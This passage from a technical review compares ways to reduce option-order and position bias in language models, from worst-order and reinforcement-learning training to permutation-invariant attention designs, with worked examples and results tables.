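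The worst order is hard to find. Four options have only 24 orders, but with more options there are soon too many to try. *The Power of Order* (2026) describes the corresponding search over the rows and columns of a table as NP-hard, meaning no known method solves it efficiently in general. Rather than try every order, *PEARL* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) trains a second network to propose difficult orders of the worked examples in a prompt. The two networks train in alternation, the second to raise the language model's loss and the language model to lower it. Only the language model is kept after training.

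The table gives results for Llama-3-8B on four tasks that were not in its fine-tuning data. The prompts use four worked examples, in all 24 possible orders. The score measures overlap with the reference answer, and the last column uses the worst order for each question.

| Fine-tuning method | Average over orders | Worst order |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.7 | 30.6 |
| Shuffled examples | 57.7 | 31.8 |
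| InfoAC | 58.6 | 33.0 |
| PEARL | 63.1 | 39.6 |

Shuffling barely improved the worst-order score, while PEARL raised it by nine points and also raised the average. The worst-order score was still more than 23 points below the average.

Worst-order training may lose its advantage when a model can memorise its training data. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) explains this problem for groups of examples. If a large network fits every training example perfectly, its loss is close to zero in every group, so minimising the worst group's loss adds nothing to minimising the average. The network can still fail on new examples from some groups. Stronger regularisation, such as stopping training early, raised accuracy on the worst groups by 10 to 40 points. Similarly, a model that has memorised the answers to its training questions in every option order would have almost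 no loss left to reduce, even in the worst order.

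## Reinforcement learning with a reward for consistent answers

The losses described so far compare the probabilities that a model gives to the options. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning often determines the choice before they reach the letter. Gradients can't pass through the random sampling of the text, so an ordinary loss on the final letter does not train the reasoning. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by having the model generate complete answers, scoring them with a rule, and making high-scoring answers more likely.

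### How GRPO rates an answer

A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for maths problems. An older method, PPO, needs a second network of similar size to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses an average instead. It samples a group of answers to one prompt, gives answer i a reward rᵢ, and computes the answer's advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (their standard deviation)

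Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of answers with a negative one. A cap on each update and a penalty for moving away from the original model keep the changes small.

Suppose right answers earn +1 and wrong ones −1, and three of four answers are right. The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. *DAPO* (2025) describes a variant that discards such prompts and samples others.

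### One group for all orders

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, point out that GRPO treats reordered copies of a question as unrelated prompts. (The first author is not the Zheng who proposed PriDe.) Their method, PA-GRPO, puts all the copies in one group:

1. Write each four-option question in five orders, the four rotations and the reversal of the original list. A comparison of two responses has only two orders.
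2. Sample eight answers in each order, which gives 40 answers for a four-option question.
3. Translate each letter into the content it stood for in that order.
4. Give each answer +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, plus λ times an agreement reward. Minor terms of ±0.1 and ±0.3 reward suitable length and format.
5. Compute the advantages from the mean and standard deviation of all the rewards together.

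For four options, the agreement reward is +1 if an answer's content is the most frequent in the group and −1 otherwise. If two contents tie for most frequent, every answer gets −1. For two options, the method pairs each answer in one order with an answer in the other order, and both get +1 if their content matches and −1 otherwise. The standard setting is λ = 1.

The effect of pooling is clearest with two samples in each of two orders, when the model is always right in one order and always wrong in the other.

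| | Order 1, both right | Order 2, both wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for accuracy | +1, +1 | −1, −1 |
| Advantage in standard GRPO | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Advantage in the pooled group | +1, +1 | −1, −1 |

The model learns nothing from standard GRPO here, even though its answer depends entirely on the order of the options. When the answers are pooled across orders, the mean reward is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so training discourages the wrong answers in order 2. That is enough to identify the right answer when there are two options, but not when there are four.

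With pooling alone, however, training still aims for high accuracy in each order, because subtracting a mean from the rewards makes the updates less noisy but hardly changes their average direction. *MJ1* (2026), which describes a model that judges images and text, also pools original and flipped orders and adds a consistency reward.

### When the agreement reward matters

In the example above, the agreement reward doesn't change the advantages. With two options, every answer disagrees with its partner and loses 1, so the rewards become 0, 0, −2 and −2. The mean is now −1, and the standard deviation is still 1.

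It does matter when the model is right twice in order 1 but only once in order 2. Let a be an answer's accuracy reward and b that of its partner. With two options, the partners agree exactly when a = b, so the agreement reward is ab and the total is

a + ab = a(1 + b).

If its partner is right, an answer earns +2 for being right and −2 for being wrong. If its partner is wrong, the answer earns 0 either way. In this case, both answers in the first pair are right and earn 2 each. In the second pair, the right answer earns 0 and the wrong one earns −2. The right answer in the second pair therefore has an advantage of −0.30, compared with +0.58 from accuracy alone, so training discourages it only because its partner was wrong.

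*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had already trained judges with a reward of 1 for being right in both orders and 0 otherwise. With this reward too, a right answer gets a higher reward than a wrong one only if the answer in the other order is also right, so the two rewards create the same incentive on average, apart from scale.

Unfortunately, with four options, the agreement reward changes the advantages only when the most frequent content is wrong, ignoring the small terms for length and format. If the most frequent content is right, right answers get +2 and all others −2. This doubles every reward, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the doubling. If there is a tie, every answer loses 1, and subtracting the mean cancels that.

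Suppose 10 of the 40 answers are right, 25 choose the same wrong option and 5 choose other wrong options.

| | Reward, accuracy only | Advantage, accuracy only | Reward with agreement | Advantage with agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right (10) | +1 | +1.73 | 0 | +0.38 |
| Most frequent wrong option (25) | −1 | −0.58 | 0 | +0.38 |
| Other wrong options (5) | −1 | −0.58 | −2 | −2.65 |

Training now encourages the popular wrong answer exactly as much as the right one. With λ = 2 it would prefer the wrong one.

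The choice of five orders can create a false majority. A model that always answers A would produce a tie over the four rotations. The reversed list also puts the originally last option at A, so that option gets 16 of the 40 answers and becomes the majority.

Zheng and colleagues tested λ at 0.5, 1 and 2 on Llama-3.1-8B. As λ increased, consistency on MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot responses, rose from 86.4% to 88.0% to 88.6%, while accuracy fell from 78.0% to 77.6% to 76.5%. The differences are small but in the direction the algebra suggests.

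Rewarding only accuracy avoids the problem. In *Towards Order Fairness*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) put the documents or worked examples in a prompt into eight orders and sample one answer for each. An answer's advantage combines its reward relative to this group of eight with the group's average reward relative to the whole batch. The signal is therefore still positive when all eight answers are right, and negative when all eight give the same wrong answer. The method was motivated by a failure of ordinary fine-tuning on eight reordered copies of each example. That fine-tuning raised the consistency of Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, from 56.9% to 59.0%, but lowered its accuracy from 22.8% to 14.4%.

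### Separating the sources of the gain

Zheng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with low-rank adapters. They used paired responses from Chatbot Arena and exam questions from MMLU, keeping only items on which Llama, before this training, changed its answer when the options were reordered. They then tested the models on seven benchmarks, using every order of the options. Four benchmarks involve choosing the better of two responses, which gives two orders, and three have four-option questions, which gives 24.

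For pairs, consistency is the share of pairs for which the model makes the same choice in both orders, or one minus the flip rate. For four-option questions, it is the share of the 24 orders in which the model picks its most frequent answer, identified by content, averaged over questions. This second measure is more lenient than one minus the flip rate, because a question with one deviating answer counts as flipped but still scores 96%.

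Llama's consistency on MT-Bench was 25.2% before training, 80.6% after standard GRPO and 88.0% after PA-GRPO. Standard GRPO accounts for 55.4 points of the 62.8-point gain. It used the same reordered prompts and training budget as PA-GRPO but treated each order as a separate question, so the remaining 7.4 points measure what pooling and the agreement reward add.

Much of the earlier gain didn't require training either. The untrained Llama's consistency was 25.2% when it answered directly and 68.2% when it reasoned step by step. Reasoning therefore accounts for 43.0 points of the gain, standard GRPO for another 12.4 and PA-GRPO for a further 7.4. But training also made direct answers more consistent, with the PA-GRPO model reaching 85.5% without writing out any reasoning.

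Subtracting the share of pairs that a model judged correctly in both orders from its consistency gives the share it judged wrongly in both.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Consistent: untrained | GRPO | PA-GRPO | Wrong in both orders: untrained | GRPO | PA-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 25.2% | 80.6% | 88.0% | 3.0% | 15.2% | 16.3% |
| JudgeBench | 34.8% | 56.1% | 58.3% | 28.7% | 27.9% | 25.9% |
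| PreferenceBench | 22.6% | 85.1% | 87.2% | 0.5% | 8.8% | 7.4% |
| RewardBench | 31.5% | 76.9% | 82.7% | 5.3% | 15.4% | 20.4% |

On RewardBench, PA-GRPO was 5.8 points more consistent than GRPO, but 5.0 of those points came from answers that were wrong in both orders. Ok and colleagues found a similar side effect when they combined predictions from two orders. On the other three benchmarks, the extra consistency came mostly or entirely from right answers.

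The largest gain on four-option questions was on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Qwen3-8B's accuracy by majority vote over all 24 orders of the options rose from 43.8% with GRPO to 56.7% with PA-GRPO. Its average accuracy in a single order rose much less, from 40.4% to 42.3%, so someone who asks each question once would notice little difference. Majority-vote accuracy rose by only 3.5 points for Llama and 1.3 points for Qwen3-32B.

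Zheng and colleagues also added the two components to GRPO separately. Llama's consistency on MT-Bench rose from 80.6% to 83.1% with the agreement reward alone, to 84.2% with pooling alone, and to 88.0% with both. On TinyMMLU, a sample of 100 MMLU questions, it rose from 77.9% to 78.8%, 79.4%, and 81.9%, respectively.

The number of orders used in training (four, five or 24) made a modest difference. Adding the reversed order to the four rotations improved results, perhaps because the reversal changes which options are neighbours. Going from five orders to 24 raised majority-vote accuracy on TinyMMLU from 75% to 77%, a difference of two questions, but took almost five times as much computation.

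Differences this small are hard to interpret without knowing how much scores vary between training runs, which Zheng and colleagues don't report. They describe their results as averages over three runs, but the majority-vote scores on TinyMMLU are all whole percentages. A single run on 100 questions would always give a whole percentage, but an average of three usually wouldn't.

The reported rise in Llama's accuracy on JudgeBench, from 48.2% with GRPO to 57.1% with PA-GRPO, must also contain an error. When each pair is judged in two orders, accuracy can't exceed the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders plus half the share whose judgment changed with the order, which is 32.4% + 20.9% = 53.3%.

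Whitehouse and colleagues tested the reward itself more clearly. They trained Llama-3.1-8B as a judge and evaluated it on 12,700 pairs of responses to maths, science, coding and other tasks with checkable answers.

| Training | Right in both orders | Changed with the order | Wrong in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2% | 44.1% | 25.7% |
| Each pair in one random order | 38.3% | 36.7% | 25.0% |
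| Each pair in both orders | 39.1% | 36.8% | 24.1% |
| Both orders, with the consistency reward | 43.9% | 28.7% | 27.4% |

Training on both orders instead of one made almost no difference. The consistency reward cut order-dependent judgements by 8.1 points, of which 4.8 became right in both orders and 3.3 became wrong in both. A judge that scored each response separately did better still, ranking 53.8% of the pairs correctly and giving equal scores to 9.4%.

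### A supervised alternative

One of the baselines for PA-GRPO was PIF, a fine-tuning method that Xue, Hu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors*. They argue that a model may identify the text of the right answer but fail to connect it with its letter. PIF therefore trains the model to produce both the text and the letter, with extra weight on the letter when the model has low confidence in it.

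It also trains on deliberately wrong answers, each of which combines the content of a wrong option with a random letter. For the retail question, one could be "B: park". If ℓ is the average log-probability of the tokens in such an answer, the loss is

L_wrong = max(0, ℓ − ln c),

where c is a small threshold such as 0.01. Training lowers the probability of the wrong answer until it falls below the threshold, and then stops.

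In experiments by Xue and colleagues, PIF evened out accuracy across letters much more than it stabilised individual answers. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on MMLU and then moved every correct option to the same letter. This changed accuracy by an average of 7.7 points after ordinary fine-tuning and 2.7 points after PIF. The average share of option orders in which the model chose its most frequent answer, judged by content rather than letter, rose only from 78.9% to 80.8%.

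Option shuffling also greatly reduced the bias, so Xue and colleagues concluded that most of the bias came from the fine-tuning data. They rejected shuffling because they assumed it had to cover all K! orders of the K options, which would take too much compute. In a separate comparison with equal compute, adding one shuffled copy of each question did no better than PIF.

PIF gave uneven results in the tests by Zheng and colleagues. Llama's consistency reached 84.6% on MT-Bench, higher than with GRPO, but was 37.1% on PreferenceBench, where accuracy fell from 60.8% to 54.3%. On ARC-Challenge, PIF scored 73.3%, while the untrained model scored 73.0% when answering directly and 84.6% with reasoning. If the PIF model answered directly, the comparison with PA-GRPO partly measures the benefit of reasoning.

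### Letters and positions after training

Reordering a list of answers normally changes both the position and the letter of each answer. Zheng and colleagues tested these two changes separately on the PA-GRPO version of Llama. In the label-only test, the letters moved while the answers stayed in place. In the order-only test, each answer moved together with its letter, so a list could begin with B.

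| Consistency after PA-GRPO | Only labels move | Only order changes | Usual reordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 92.2% | 85.1% | 88.0% |
| JudgeBench | 79.0% | 45.5% | 58.3% |
| PreferenceBench | 62.8% | 66.9% | 87.2% |
| RewardBench | 87.5% | 82.0% | 82.7% |
| GPQA | 67.2% | 65.0% | 57.2% |
| ARC-Challenge | 95.6% | 91.9% | 92.9% |
| TinyMMLU | 83.8% | 80.5% | 81.9% |

Changing the order disturbed the answers more than changing the labels on six of the seven benchmarks. The gap was largest on JudgeBench, which contains difficult pairs in which one response is objectively better. The 45.5% there is below the 50% expected from independent coin flips, so the model still had a strong tendency to choose by position.

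On PreferenceBench, by contrast, the model was 87.2% consistent in the format it was trained on, but more than 20 points less consistent in both unusual formats. Its consistency there depended partly on letters appearing in their normal order. In the label-only test on GPQA, the model was right 22.0% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing.

Zheng and colleagues did not run these two tests on the untrained model or the GRPO baseline. It is therefore unclear whether PA-GRPO reduced letter effects more than position effects, or whether position effects were stronger from the start.

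## Architectures that cannot see option order

Losses and rewards can discourage a model from using the order of the options, but the order is still in its input. Scoring each option in a separate run removes the order, but it requires one run per option and prevents the model from comparing them. A modified transformer can instead process the question and all the options in a single run and still give each option the same probability regardless of order. The modification starts all options at the same position and prevents each option's tokens from attending to those of another.

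### Shared positions and blocked attention

In the retail example with three options, suppose the question fills positions 0 to 9, "overpriced" is two tokens, "expensive" and "buying" are one each, and the word "Answer" follows the list.

| | Question | over | priced | expensive | buying | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 0–9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
| Shared positions | 0–9 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 10 | 12 |

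Position numbers restart at 10 for every option and continue after the longest one. They still increase within each option, which preserves its word order. The second change is to the attention mask. In an ordinary decoder, "expensive" attends to the question, to "over" and "priced", and to itself. With the new mask, it attends only to the question and itself, while "Answer" still attends to everything before it.

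A decoder needs both changes. With shared positions alone, "expensive" attends to "overpriced" only when it comes second in the list, so its vector depends on the order. With blocked attention alone, "expensive" is two places before "Answer" in the list above but four places before "Answer" when listed first, which changes the rotary score. In *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning*, McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues (2024) tested each change separately on part of MMLU. Blocking attention reduced the difference between the original and reversed orders much more than sharing positions did, though the effect varied between models.

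An encoder has no causal mask, so giving all options the same positions is enough to make it invariant to their order. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) points out that swapping two options then only reorders the terms that attention sums. SEP-C, the forerunner from the BERT maths experiment, relied on this and lost the information about which tokens belonged to the same option. Blocked attention restores that information.

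The result is exact, and the proof extends the earlier one for attention without positions. Let Π reorder the options as blocks. With ordinary positions, the network then receives ΠX + P. Shared positions move with their option, so it receives Π(X + P), which is what equivariance requires. From here on, let X include the positions, let Z be the matrix of attention scores, and let M be the mask, with 1 where one token may attend to another and 0 elsewhere. Egressy and Stühmer prove that the reordering turns Z into ΠZΠᵀ. It also turns M into ΠMΠᵀ, because their mask depends only on whether two tokens belong to different options. The attention weights A then become ΠAΠᵀ, and the layer's output is

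ΠAΠᵀ · ΠXW_V = Π · AXW_V.

Every token keeps its output vector, and the same argument applies to the next layer. "Answer" does not move, so the probabilities the model computes from its vector are the same for every option order.

However, computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Egressy and Stühmer trained in 16-bit precision but tested in 32-bit precision, where they found no inconsistencies.

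The guarantee also requires removing the option letters, because letters that stay in place while the contents move reveal the order. The model instead scores the text of each option, and this change alone makes a large difference. Cheng and colleagues applied both changes to vision-language models. They first tested an unmodified LLaVA-1.5-7B on 191 questions about details in pictures. It gave the same answer in every option order on 17% of the questions when it chose by letter, and on 61% when the options had no letters and it chose by content.

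### The same mask with and without training

Set-Based Prompting, the method of McIlroy-Young and colleagues, applies both changes to a trained decoder without further training. On CSQA, most of the GPT-2, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models scored within the range set by two ordinary runs, one in the original option order and one in reverse. The exception, Llama 3 8B Instruct, did worse. On MMLU, the researchers ran some models in all 24 option orders. Set-Based Prompting matched or beat the middle half of those results for Llama 2, but did as badly as the worst order for Llama 3.

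Kinder, Edman and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Overload*, call the same construction set encoding. It lowered four models' MMLU accuracy by up to 10% without training, but brief fine-tuning largely closed the gap. They also fine-tuned the models on answer keys in which the first option was correct 25%, 40%, 70% or 100% of the time. At 100%, the models without set encoding learned to choose the first option almost always and scored 25%. With set encoding, the skew had no effect on accuracy, because the input doesn't indicate which option comes first.

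Set-LLM, by Egressy and Stühmer, also lets the prompt's tokens attend in both directions, as in an encoder. The options still cannot attend to one another, but each option and the question can attend to each other. Information about one option can then reach another through the question in two layers. Set-Based Prompting and set encoding keep the causal mask, so the question's tokens never attend to the options and information cannot pass between options this way.

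Set-LLM needs fine-tuning, which Egressy and Stühmer did first on about 10,000 general instructions and then on each benchmark's own training questions. The table shows the cumulative effect of the changes on ARC-Challenge for Gemma 2B, a small Google decoder. Every row uses the same training.

| Gemma 2B on ARC-Challenge | Average over orders | Correct in every order |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoder | 56.3% | 26.9% |
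| Two-way attention, ordinary positions | 61.3% | 34.5% |
| Two-way attention, shared positions | 56.5% | 56.5% |
| Set-LLM (shared positions, options blocked) | 65.0% | 65.0% |

Set-LLM averages 8.7 points more than the ordinary decoder, but 4.9 of those points come from letting the prompt's tokens attend in both directions, which does not by itself make the model invariant. In the version with shared positions, blocking attention between the options added 8.5 points on one benchmark and between 2.2 and 3.9 on the other three, probably because it marks which tokens belong together.

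Across five models and four benchmarks, Set-LLM had a higher average score than the ordinary fine-tuned model in 18 of 20 cases and beat a majority vote over the option orders in 16. The advantage shrinks in larger models. On ARC-Challenge, Llama 3.1 8B scored 84.1% as a Set-LLM, 83.0% as an ordinary decoder and 85.3% with majority voting. Egressy and Stühmer list a single random seed, so differences of about a percentage point may be noise.

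### Attention between documents with reassigned positions

PINE, which Wang and colleagues proposed in the paper that traced order effects to the mask and the position encoding, keeps the attention between items. It was designed for documents, but the items can also be answers that a model has to judge. It works as follows:

1. Every document attends to every other document. Within a document, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens.
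2. When a document's tokens send out queries, the model treats that document as the last in the list, because a decoder has only ever attended to earlier text.
3. The model places the other documents by how strongly the querying document attends to them before any position encoding. The strongest gets the nearest place.

Wang and colleagues prove that the output can't depend on the order of the input, since none of these steps uses that order. Without any training, PINE raised the accuracy of Llama-3-70B on RewardBench's reasoning pairs from 78.9% to 87.6%, and on the whole benchmark from 76.0% to 77.4%. On the reasoning pairs, Llama-3-8B scored 65.3% unmodified and 73.4% with PINE, but 56.5% with an older, untrained design that shares positions and blocks attention.

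PINE's proof assumes that no two documents get the same attention score. Yoon, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *RoToR*, found that ties are common because the scores are often too close for 16-bit numbers to distinguish. The input order can then determine how ties are broken. With 30 documents, PINE produced only 17.3 different scores on average.

RoToR sorts the documents once, alphabetically or by another rule that ignores the input order. It then rotates the sorted list so that each document comes last when the queries are from its own tokens. If the sorted order is A, B, C, the order is B, C, A for queries from document A and C, A, B for queries from document B. For queries from the text after the list, the order is always A, B, C.

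Yoon and colleagues compared the methods on questions whose answer is in one of 10, 20 or 30 documents. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over the tested positions of the document containing the answer.

| | 10 documents | 20 documents | 30 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 52.6% | 52.7% | 52.8% |
| Set-Based Prompting | 42.5% | 26.3% | 14.1% |
| PINE | 58.8% | 55.7% | 54.3% |
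| RoToR | 61.5% | 60.0% | 59.2% |

On MMLU, none of the three methods raised average accuracy. Across the reorderings of the options, the unmodified model averaged 65.5%, PINE 63.6%, RoToR 62.8% and Set-Based Prompting 31.6%. Set-Based Prompting's score is far lower than McIlroy-Young and colleagues' own results suggest. The prompt may be the reason, since Yoon and colleagues had the models answer with a letter, which Set-Based Prompting is meant to avoid. The letters would also explain why RoToR's accuracy still fell from 63.2% to 62.6% when the options were reversed.

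Sorting the options alphabetically before giving them to an unmodified model reduces the flip rate to zero with almost no extra computation. The position bias remains, because an option still gains or loses depending on where it falls in the alphabetical order. RoToR's rotation reduces this bias but doesn't remove it, because tokens after the list still attend to the documents in sorted order. Reversing the alphabetical order lowered RoToR's score with 30 documents from 59.2% to 57.8%. Architectures that give all options the same positions avoid this bias.

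The methods also differ in what they cost to run.

| Method | Attention between items | Training | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-Based Prompting | None | None | Slightly less computation than an ordinary run |
| Set encoding | None | Optional | No extra computation |
| Set-LLM | Only through the question | Required | 365 seconds on ARC-Challenge, against 358 for the ordinary model and 8,621 for a vote over all orders |
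| PINE | Both directions | None | About 2 times an ordinary run with two items, 8 times with 20 |
| RoToR | Both directions | None | 10% less than PINE with four items, 43% less with 30 |

Set-LLM's times leave out the slowdown from using 32-bit precision instead of the usual 16-bit. Wang and colleagues did not optimise PINE's code, so it could probably run faster.

### Comparisons, unfamiliar inputs and "all of the above"

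Blocking attention between options may make them harder to compare. In an ordinary decoder, the second option's vectors can include information about the first, and McIlroy-Young and colleagues list the loss of this information among the likely reasons for lower accuracy. The model can still compare the options later, in the tokens that follow the list and attend to all of it.

Kinder and colleagues used HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from two documents, to test whether that is enough. To answer when the singer of Radiohead was born, for example, a model must get the singer's name from one document and the date from another. On prompts of up to 8,000 tokens, fine-tuned Llama 3 answered 47% of questions correctly when the documents could not attend to one another and 53% when they could. Before fine-tuning, the scores were 17% and 45%. Most of the loss therefore came from the unfamiliar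 format, but a gap of six points remained after fine-tuning. Models that have not been fine-tuned for the format can also fail at very simple tasks. When asked to name the three items in a list of apple, potato and tomato, Llama 3 replied that there was only one, potato.

Some recent decision models compare the options in a separate stage. *LightDecision-1* (2026) describes a model that encodes each option in its own branch, then lets the resulting K vectors attend to one another without any position signal. Reordering the options reorders the rows and columns of the K × K score matrix together, so each option keeps its probability. *Narrow Decision Models* proposes a similar stage. Other models rely only on the mask and shared positions. One of these is Von 1.2, and Liu and colleagues report that this approach removed every answer flip in its order test. Another, bev-decider, also starts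 every option at the same position and processes them in parallel.

A second objection is that the format is unlike anything in the model's training data. Brown and McIlroy (2025), in *Order Independence With Finetuning*, responded by fine-tuning two Llama 2 models on MMLU questions in the Set-Based Prompting format. Let p be the average log-probability per token of the correct answer, and n₁ to n_k those of the wrong ones. Their loss is

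L = max(0, m − (p − max(n₁, …, n_k))),

which is zero once the correct answer leads the best wrong one by the margin m. On CSQA, which was not in the training data, both models then scored higher than the share of questions they had originally got right in at least one of two orders. General language ability hardly suffered, with the base model's perplexity on Wikipedia text rising from 12.66 to 12.76.

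The ordinary log loss lowered accuracy in the same experiment. Brown and McIlroy attribute this to the loss not directly penalising a wrong answer that scores almost as high as the right one. But Egressy and Stühmer got good results training Set-LLM with the log loss, so the margin is not essential. Cheng and colleagues instead used distillation from the unmodified model, which beat fine-tuning on correct answers by 2.0 to 4.2 points.

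The hardest cases are options that refer to other options. "A and C" means nothing without letters, and "all of the above" has its intended meaning only when it comes last. Kinder and colleagues removed such questions, 6.5% of MMLU, from their test. In *LightDecision-1*, options have names, so a reference by name stays correct when the options are reordered.

Yoon and colleagues run both the unmodified model and RoToR on each question and take the more confident answer, after adding 0.2 to the unmodified model's probability. This brought the MMLU average to 65.7%, just above the unmodified model's 65.5%, but lost most of RoToR's gain in stability. The standard deviation of accuracy across orders was 0.9 points, compared with 1.0 for the unmodified model and 0.7 for RoToR alone. These improvements are small for a method that needs two runs per question, although always picking the correct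 answer when either run produced it would have reached 72.7%.

### Choosing a favourable order

In *Embracing Positional Bias in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Permutation Equivariant Neural Networks*, Jiao, Huang and Zhang (2026) argue that order effects are worth exploiting. The share of MMLU questions that Llama-2-7B answered correctly in at least one option order was about 8 points higher than its accuracy in the original order, while the share it answered correctly in every order was over 22 points lower. A system that could find a good order for each question would be both more accurate and more stable.

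The EMBER network receives the question and the options without position information and outputs an order for the options. The language model answers the question with the options in that order, and the system maps the answer back to the original order. Like alphabetical sorting, EMBER is meant to produce the same arrangement however the options arrive, but its ordering is learned. This makes the whole system permutation-equivariant.

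To choose, EMBER computes a feature for each of the n! orders. For an order p it compares the outermost pair of options, then the next pair inwards, and so on, with decreasing weight:

B_p = Σᵢ λⁱ D(option in slot i, option in slot n + 1 − i), for i up to n/2

Here D is a learned comparison and λ is a number between 0 and 1. Further attention layers turn these features into one score per order, and the order with the highest score is selected. Training uses labelled questions and the log loss of the language model's answer. A second loss keeps the scores apart, because a tie would let the input order affect the result again. With this second loss, Llama-2-7B was right in every order on 39.4% of MMLU questions, compared with 12.9% without it.

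EMBER raised the accuracy of six models by 2.6 to 8.4 points on MMLU and by 1.7 to 6.7 points on ARC-Challenge. Accuracy in every order was within 0.2 points of ordinary accuracy. PriDe, which divides out an average letter prior, raised MMLU accuracy by 1.2 to 4.1 points.

These gains are weaker evidence for the usefulness of position bias than they appear. A model that always answers A is right in at least one order on every question, so its potential by that measure is 100%. An order favours such a model only if it puts the correct option first, so finding that order amounts to answering the question. Jiao and colleagues report that EMBER moves correct options towards the letters where Llama-2-7B is most accurate. With EMBER, Falcon-7B's score on MMLU rose from 24.8%, no better than guessing, to 33.2%. Part of the improvement may therefore come from what EMBER learned about the answers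 from its labels.

PriDe uses no labels, so a fine-tuned model would have been a fairer comparison. Plain averaging over four option orders also needs no labels, and it gave Khan and colleagues' two small Qwen models gains of similar size.

Once trained, EMBER needs only one run of the language model plus a network of 2.4 million parameters. But it requires labelled questions (here, 70% of MMLU) and access to the language model's embeddings, which rules out models available only through a commercial service. The number of features is a tighter limit, because four options need 24, eight need 40,320 and ten need more than 3.6 million.

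## An encoder decision model trained with and without shuffling

Few studies compare shuffled training with a change of architecture on the same model and data. Khan and L made this comparison in November 2026 with Laya, the small encoder whose slot and letter preferences came up earlier. They fine-tuned it on the same 2,818 examples in three ways: with the options in a fixed order, with the options shuffled, and with a layout in which options share positions and can't attend to one another.

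### How position reaches Laya's scores

Laya is a typed decision model. A caller sends it a text, such as a customer message, with a question and a list of allowed answers. Laya returns a probability for each answer and generates no text. Its encoder is ModernBERT-large, which *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes as having 28 layers, ten with full attention and 18 with the narrow window described earlier.

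The input consists of the question, then the options with a mask token in front of each, then the text to be judged. Laya processes it as follows:

1. The encoder runs once over the whole sequence and produces a vector at each option's mask token.
2. Laya adds a vector for the type of question, which is the same for every option.
3. Two more transformer layers let the option vectors attend to one another.
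4. A shared scorer turns each vector into one number, and a softmax turns the numbers into probabilities.

Only the first step involves position. The two layers in step 3 have full attention and no position encoding, so they are permutation-equivariant, and any order effect must come from the encoder.

The released model was right 77.1% of the time when the correct option came first and 67.0% when it came last. Khan and L had expected accuracy to be highest at the two ends of the list, because the first option is next to the question in the encoder's input and the last is next to the text, but accuracy did not follow that pattern.

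### Extra training, shuffling and layout

The test had 951 questions, such as which department should handle a message or which of twelve topics a support ticket is about. Each question had three, five or twelve options. Khan and L tested the three- and five-option questions in every cyclic order and the twelve-option questions in six random orders. The last column of the table comes from a separate test of the 270 twelve-option questions in 24 random orders.

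| Version of Laya | Flip rate | Flip rate, English only | Average accuracy | Flip rate, 12 options in 24 orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 25.8% | 19.7% | 69.1% | 35.2% |
| Fine-tuned, fixed order | 11.4% | 8.3% | 86.6% | 13.0% |
| Fine-tuned, shuffled | 7.2% | 4.5% | 86.3% | 10.7% |
| Fine-tuned, shuffled, parallel layout | 0.5% | 0.3% | 86.0% | 0.0% |

Fine-tuning with shuffling lowered the flip rate by 18.6 points. The extra training alone accounts for 14.4 points, or 77% of the drop, and shuffling accounts for the other 4.2. Khan and L give a 95% interval of 2.2 to 6.4 points for the effect of shuffling, but this interval includes only the uncertainty from the choice of test questions.

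Repeated training runs make the effect of shuffling less certain. Four runs with shuffling had flip rates of 7.2%, 9.6%, 7.9% and 9.3% (mean 8.5%), and three runs without it had 11.4%, 13.8% and 8.6% (mean 11.3%). The difference is 2.8 points, with a standard error of about 1.6. On these figures, shuffling accounts for about a sixth of the improvement, and its true contribution could be close to zero.

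A small effect from shuffling is plausible here because the training examples were spread evenly over the labels. Even in a fixed order, each slot was correct about equally often, so the model could gain little accuracy by favouring one. Liu and colleagues also found that reshuffling added little when the answer key was already balanced.

The larger gain from extra training fits the idea that a position preference decides only close questions. As the model learned the task, fewer questions were close. Khan and L divided the questions into three equal groups by the released model's confidence, the average probability it gave to its chosen answers. The lowest group had 317 questions, but after shuffled training only 19 fell below the same cut-off.

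Shuffled training removed the model's average bias towards particular slots, but the model was still sensitive to order. In the test with 24 orders, accuracy depended on the slot of the correct option after fixed-order training, but not detectably after shuffled training. Individual answers still changed with the order on 10.7% of questions after shuffled training, compared with 13.0% after fixed-order training.

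A slot preference also reappeared when all twelve options had identical descriptions. The released model gave its most favoured slot 4.9 times the probability of its least favoured one. The ratio was 1.4 after fixed-order training, 2.2 after shuffled training and 1.2 with the parallel layout, so shuffling did no better than fixed-order training on this measure. The 1.2 ratio with the parallel layout may not be a position effect, because the options still had different letters and the model still favoured some letters over others.

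Khan and L did not train the parallel layout without shuffling, so their experiment can't show whether both are needed. Amit's *Permutation-Robust Decision Modeling with Candidate-Independent Block-Causal Attention* (2026) tested the components separately in Gemma 3 1B, a small decoder, by comparing each question's original order with five others.

| Gemma 3 1B | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary attention and positions | 8.30% |
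| Shared positions only | 12.16% |
| Blocked attention between options only | 3.82% |
| Both changes | 0.11% |
| Both changes, trained without shuffling | 0.04% |

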